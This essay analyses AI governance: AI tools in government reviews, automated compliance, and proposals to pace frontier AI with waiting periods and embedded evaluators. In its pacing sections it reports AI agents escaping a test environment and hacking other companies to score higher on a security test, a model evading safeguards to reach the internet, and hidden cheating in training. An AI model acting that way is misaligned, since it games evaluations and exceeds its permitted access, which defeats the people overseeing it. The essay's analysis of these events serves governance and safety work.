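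Judging by the same figures, agencies can rush even without a crisis. They must describe their safeguards for high-impact uses, where AI is the main basis for a decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. Meanwhile, old procedures still slow careful projects. Agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then.

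### Rules that start when compliance becomes cheap

Companies do much of the work of governance, such as testing products and filing reports. Two legal scholars, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI will make much of this work cheaper. AI agents could run safety tests, watch for security incidents, write the reports a law requires and answer regulators' questions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that automation will be the only feasible way for companies to comply, because AI systems are too complex and change too fast for manual methods.

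O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of models that make an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. Experts now have to assess largely by hand whether a model meets that threshold, which a small company may be unable to afford. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. In their illustration, the test must wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. It must also cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people can review.

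Legislators who disagree about when to regulate could pass such a law now, and anyone who builds the test could then expect a market for it. But *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) discusses the objection that the incentives to build compliance tools are weak. Developers are well placed to build this test, and those that dislike the law could delay it by not building the test.

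O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability may arrive before the test does, in which case the law would take effect too late. Their accuracy condition makes this likely. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to run it on about 300 dangerous models and find that it catches every one. There aren't that many dangerous models, and showing that even one model is dangerous requires the slow expert trials that the test is meant to replace. A looser condition would let the law take effect sooner, but with a less reliable test.

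Some burdens of regulation would remain however good AI became. Software agents cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a legally required six-month wait before a developer releases a model's weights. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI may bring the cost of paperwork close to zero but does not remove the cost of changing what a company does. Automated compliance therefore suits laws that require reports, such as California's SB 53, better than laws that would delay or block a model.

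### How accurate AI review is

Some of the best measurements come from Britain, where the government runs about 600 public consultations a year. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool, Consult, that finds common themes in the responses. Officials edit the list, and Consult then assigns themes to each response. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time.

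A more detailed test used a consultation on disability benefits. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The unit measured agreement on each response with the F1 score:

F1 = 2b / (2b + t + r)

Here b is the number of themes that both the tool and the reviewer chose, t the number that only the tool chose, and r the number that only the reviewer chose. If the tool chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between the tool and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers.

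The test cannot show that the tool is more reliable than a person, because every reviewer started from the tool's answer and corrected it. Two people who separately edit the same draft will often differ more from each other than from the draft. The result suggests that the tool made few glaring errors, since both reviewers would have corrected those in the same way. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool's usual mistake was to leave something out, which a hurried reader easily overlooks.

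The corrections moved the common themes by only half a place in the rankings on average, so the tool is good enough for finding the most common opinions. But a rare comment can matter more, for instance if a single engineer explains why a proposed safety rule would not work. The tool did equally well whether or not respondents said they were disabled. Computer Weekly reports that researchers who evaluated a similar tool at the UK's Department for Transport warned that AI may do worse on responses in poor English or slang.

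Reviewers in the benefits test took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that speed, checking all the water responses would take more than 260 hours. If the experts' 22 hours was their total working time, they could have checked only about a twelfth of the responses individually. Checking a sample is reasonable for a survey of opinion, but it would be much riskier for a drug application because one misread trial can matter more than all the rest.

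### Shared errors and missing staff

A regulator could have a second AI system check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. If each misses a share m of violations, and the correlation between their misses is c, the share that both miss is

m² + c·m·(1 − m)

If two AI models check for violations and each misses 10%, 1% of violations get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% do when the correlation between misses is 0.5. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the second model from another supplier may therefore help less than hoped, though using the same model twice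 is probably worse.

Staff are supposed to catch what AI misses, but some agencies now have far fewer staff. The US Department of Transportation lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the year after Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Early versions of Elsa cited studies that did not exist, which a reviewer can discover only by looking for them. Athni also worries that errors will spread from one stage of a review to the next, and that reviewers who seldom read the original evidence will lose the ability to judge it.

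Courts are another check, because American agencies have to give sound reasons for their rules. An agency that drafts a regulation in 30 days saves no time if a court strikes it down two years later. Former officials told Lee that judges may overturn rules made with AI, since it is generally impossible to tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, adds that agencies usually buy AI under rules for commercial products, which are badly suited to making a supplier disclose how it trained a model.

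### Dependence on AI companies

The government often buys these tools from companies it also has to oversee. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that Trump then told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. According to FedScoop, the Treasury and NASA were among the agencies that stopped or planned to. The State Department switched its in-house chatbot to an OpenAI model (Geo News, *US State Department switches to OpenAI*). In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

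A district judge ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts a month later.

Agencies can evidently replace a chatbot quickly, but replacing a model in a review procedure should take longer because staff have to retest the procedure. The government's dispute with Anthropic is also some evidence that a government that uses AI will still dare to act against its suppliers. But several rival products were available, and the government was punishing Anthropic for restricting its product, not for selling an unsafe one. An agency with only one suitable supplier might be more cautious.

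### When the obstacle is political

Some sceptics think better tools will change little because organisations already ignore good methods that need no AI. Leaders could, for example, put probabilities on their forecasts and later check how accurate they were, but few do. On this view, an organisation has to care about governing well before AI can help it.

The history of the EU's AI Act partly supports the sceptics. Legal checks, translation and formal votes took almost eight months. If AI had helped to cut that to two, the Act would still have taken about 33 months, down from 39. Much of the remaining time was taken up by disagreements that no drafting tool could have settled.

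The objection has less force where officials want to do the work but lack the time, as with the British consultations. Cheaper compliance could also change the politics a little. Opponents of AI laws often argue that small companies cannot afford to comply, and a reliable test for $10,000 would largely answer that argument. But even a free test would not reduce opposition from a developer that objects to a law because it would keep its best model off the market.

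## Slowing AI development to give institutions time

AI can speed up governance only to a point, because better tools cannot make legislators agree. The gap between AI and governance also narrows if AI improves more slowly. Supporters call this pacing, and in 2026 the idea spread from campaigners to people who build the most capable models.

### From an employees' letter to an outline for a law

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories fear that once AI does AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Within days, the programmer Simon Willison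 counted 1,324 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wanted governments involved because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by refusing. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that the employees asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

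In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI development to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

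He proposed three steps. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second may need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down could break antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on how developers could jointly stop work after a dangerous test result, also names antitrust law as an obstacle.

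### The five principles

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five principles. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
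2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private firms would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees would check a company's safety practices from inside.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
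5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The third principle has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic's safety reports, though hundreds of pages long, contain only what the company decides to include. Evaluators who already work in the building could also start a study without spending weeks arranging interviews and access to data. But after some years they might come to see things as the staff do, which is a common worry about bank supervisors too.

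The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not want to ban every use of AI in research, since developers have long used it for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A waiting period limits use by date instead of by type of work.

Legislators would still have to decide which models must wait. If the rule covered only large improvements, a developer could avoid it by making many small ones. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the new version. During the wait, staff could use that version only for safety testing,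 though they could continue training it. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

### How pacing differs from a pause or a ban

A pause would stop development, whereas the waiting period alone would let companies keep training and selling new models. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 (ITPro, *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, now wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

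Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first and does not want to lose the technology's benefits. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to Amodei's fourth principle, though Amodei would require developers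 to wait before using a stronger model in research instead of imposing a ban.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security staff may use the model during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of competitive pressure.

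Anthropic says it will use its six-week training delay to improve the next model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. It reports finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Parekh says the company's own models did much of the searching.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic has also delayed training, by its own account without such an incident, so two leading developers have now slowed down without a law requiring it. In June, a critic quoted by Scientific American doubted that Anthropic's talk of slowing down was genuine. Anthropic's delay, though short, is some evidence that it was.

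### How much time a wait gains

Suppose a developer takes six months to build each generation of models and must wait 90 days before starting the next. If it can do nothing useful during the wait, each generation takes nine months. The developer then produces four generations instead of six in three years, so the pace falls by a third. A 14-day wait would reduce the pace by only 7%.

The table shows how many new generations would appear while an institution completes a task, using times from earlier cases.

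| Task | Time taken | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Filling an average US federal post | 101 days | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| California's SB 53, including the vetoed first attempt | 23 months | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

A single 90-day wait would be long enough for a study like METR's and almost long enough to fill a federal post. Waits of 14 days or six weeks would be too short for either. Even with 90-day waits, a law that took as long as the EU's would come into force four generations of AI models after it was proposed.

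These figures are probably too favourable, because research would continue with the previous model. If a generation normally takes g days, the wait is w days, and research during the wait runs at a share v of its usual speed, the new pace as a share of the old one is

g / (g + (1 − v)·w)

If researchers can work at 80% of their usual speed with the previous model, they lose only 18 days of progress during a 90-day wait, and the pace falls by 9%.

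More detailed forecasts also suggest a modest gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14-day waits by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both sets of estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain.

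Lifland's model also suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay very substantial. Both can be right, because a company that delays by six weeks may lose much of its lead over a rival while barely changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability. Anthropic still gets six more weeks to secure its systems before training the delayed AI model.

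In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says all this is far too little. If Anthropic is six generations away from AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. Amodei says the wait may get longer, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique while the stakes are lower.

### Rivals who do not wait

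The more a wait delays research, the more time institutions gain, but the more of their lead over China American developers lose. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down and each 90-day wait delayed American research by the full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. If each wait delayed research by only 18 days, the lead would last at least ten generations, but institutions would gain very little time.

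Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating with it. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers somewhat if they learn partly from American models, though nobody knows by how much.

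Lifland doubts that an American slowdown can be enough, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research immediately to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

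Any agreement also needs a way to detect violations. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), Emre Kazim notes that the United States and the Soviet Union did not rely on each other's word when they limited nuclear weapons in 1972, but used their own satellites and other technology to check compliance. He supports international talks but does not want safety to depend on their success. He argues that evaluators can work even in a market that rewards speed, whereas a collective slowdown asks companies to act against their own interests. This is a good reason to introduce embedded evaluators first, since they would be useful even without an agreement and could later check whether American companies keep to a waiting period.

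### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford them more easily than a newcomer.

Some details of the plan count against this charge. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. Amodei wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also says that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits, although a company seeking favours would probably want that protection. The waiting period would also do little to protect the leading developer, because it restricts the newest and strongest models, and rivals with weaker ones could catch up.

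The charge is more plausible for companies just below the leaders, which would face the new costs as they reached the frontier. Congress could reduce this problem by paying evaluators from a common fund, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

Slowing down has not obviously hurt Anthropic so far. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Volatile shares can rise for many reasons, so the increase shows only that investors did not panic. If investors do reward caution, competition may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than the employees assumed in their letter.

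### Whether institutions would use the time

Extra time helps little if nobody uses it. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how stronger ones might deceive people or cheat. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can now study it.

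This answer works for alignment research but less well for governments. A company can move staff to safety work within weeks, while Congress may spend an extra year on the same disagreements. A delay helps most when officials already have a task that takes a known amount of time, such as hiring evaluators or building a test.

Slowing AI development also does nothing directly for the companies that use AI. Those without a basic framework for governing it are behind on models they already have, and delaying the next model will not give them a framework. A slower pace would still make reorganisation more worthwhile for companies that start it, because new procedures would stay useful for longer. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold during a two-year reorganisation. Cutting the pace by a third would reduce that growth to 16-fold.

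### How to tell whether a delay was well used

The number of security problems fixed is weak evidence that a delay improved security, because 18,000 small faults may matter less than one that lets a thief copy a model's weights. A better test would be to give the same outside experts the same time and budget to break in before and after the delay. For alignment, researchers could compare models trained with the old and new methods on tests the training staff had never seen. They should look for hidden cheating as well as cheating disclosed in the model's output, given what happened in Google's training run.

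Anthropic could publish which faults its testers found during the 14-day wait and what it changed as a result. If they never found anything, the model might be safe or the wait might be too short. Testing revealed some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

Governments could be judged by what they have done by a given date, such as hiring evaluators, putting tests into use or bringing an enforceable rule into force. Some of this would have happened anyway, so officials and companies should publish their existing schedules before a delay begins and show afterwards what they finished sooner relative to the next model. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he is not satisfied in January, but others could not easily check his judgement. If the company published its targets now and let embedded evaluators report whether it had met them, outsiders could judge whether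 it was right to resume training.
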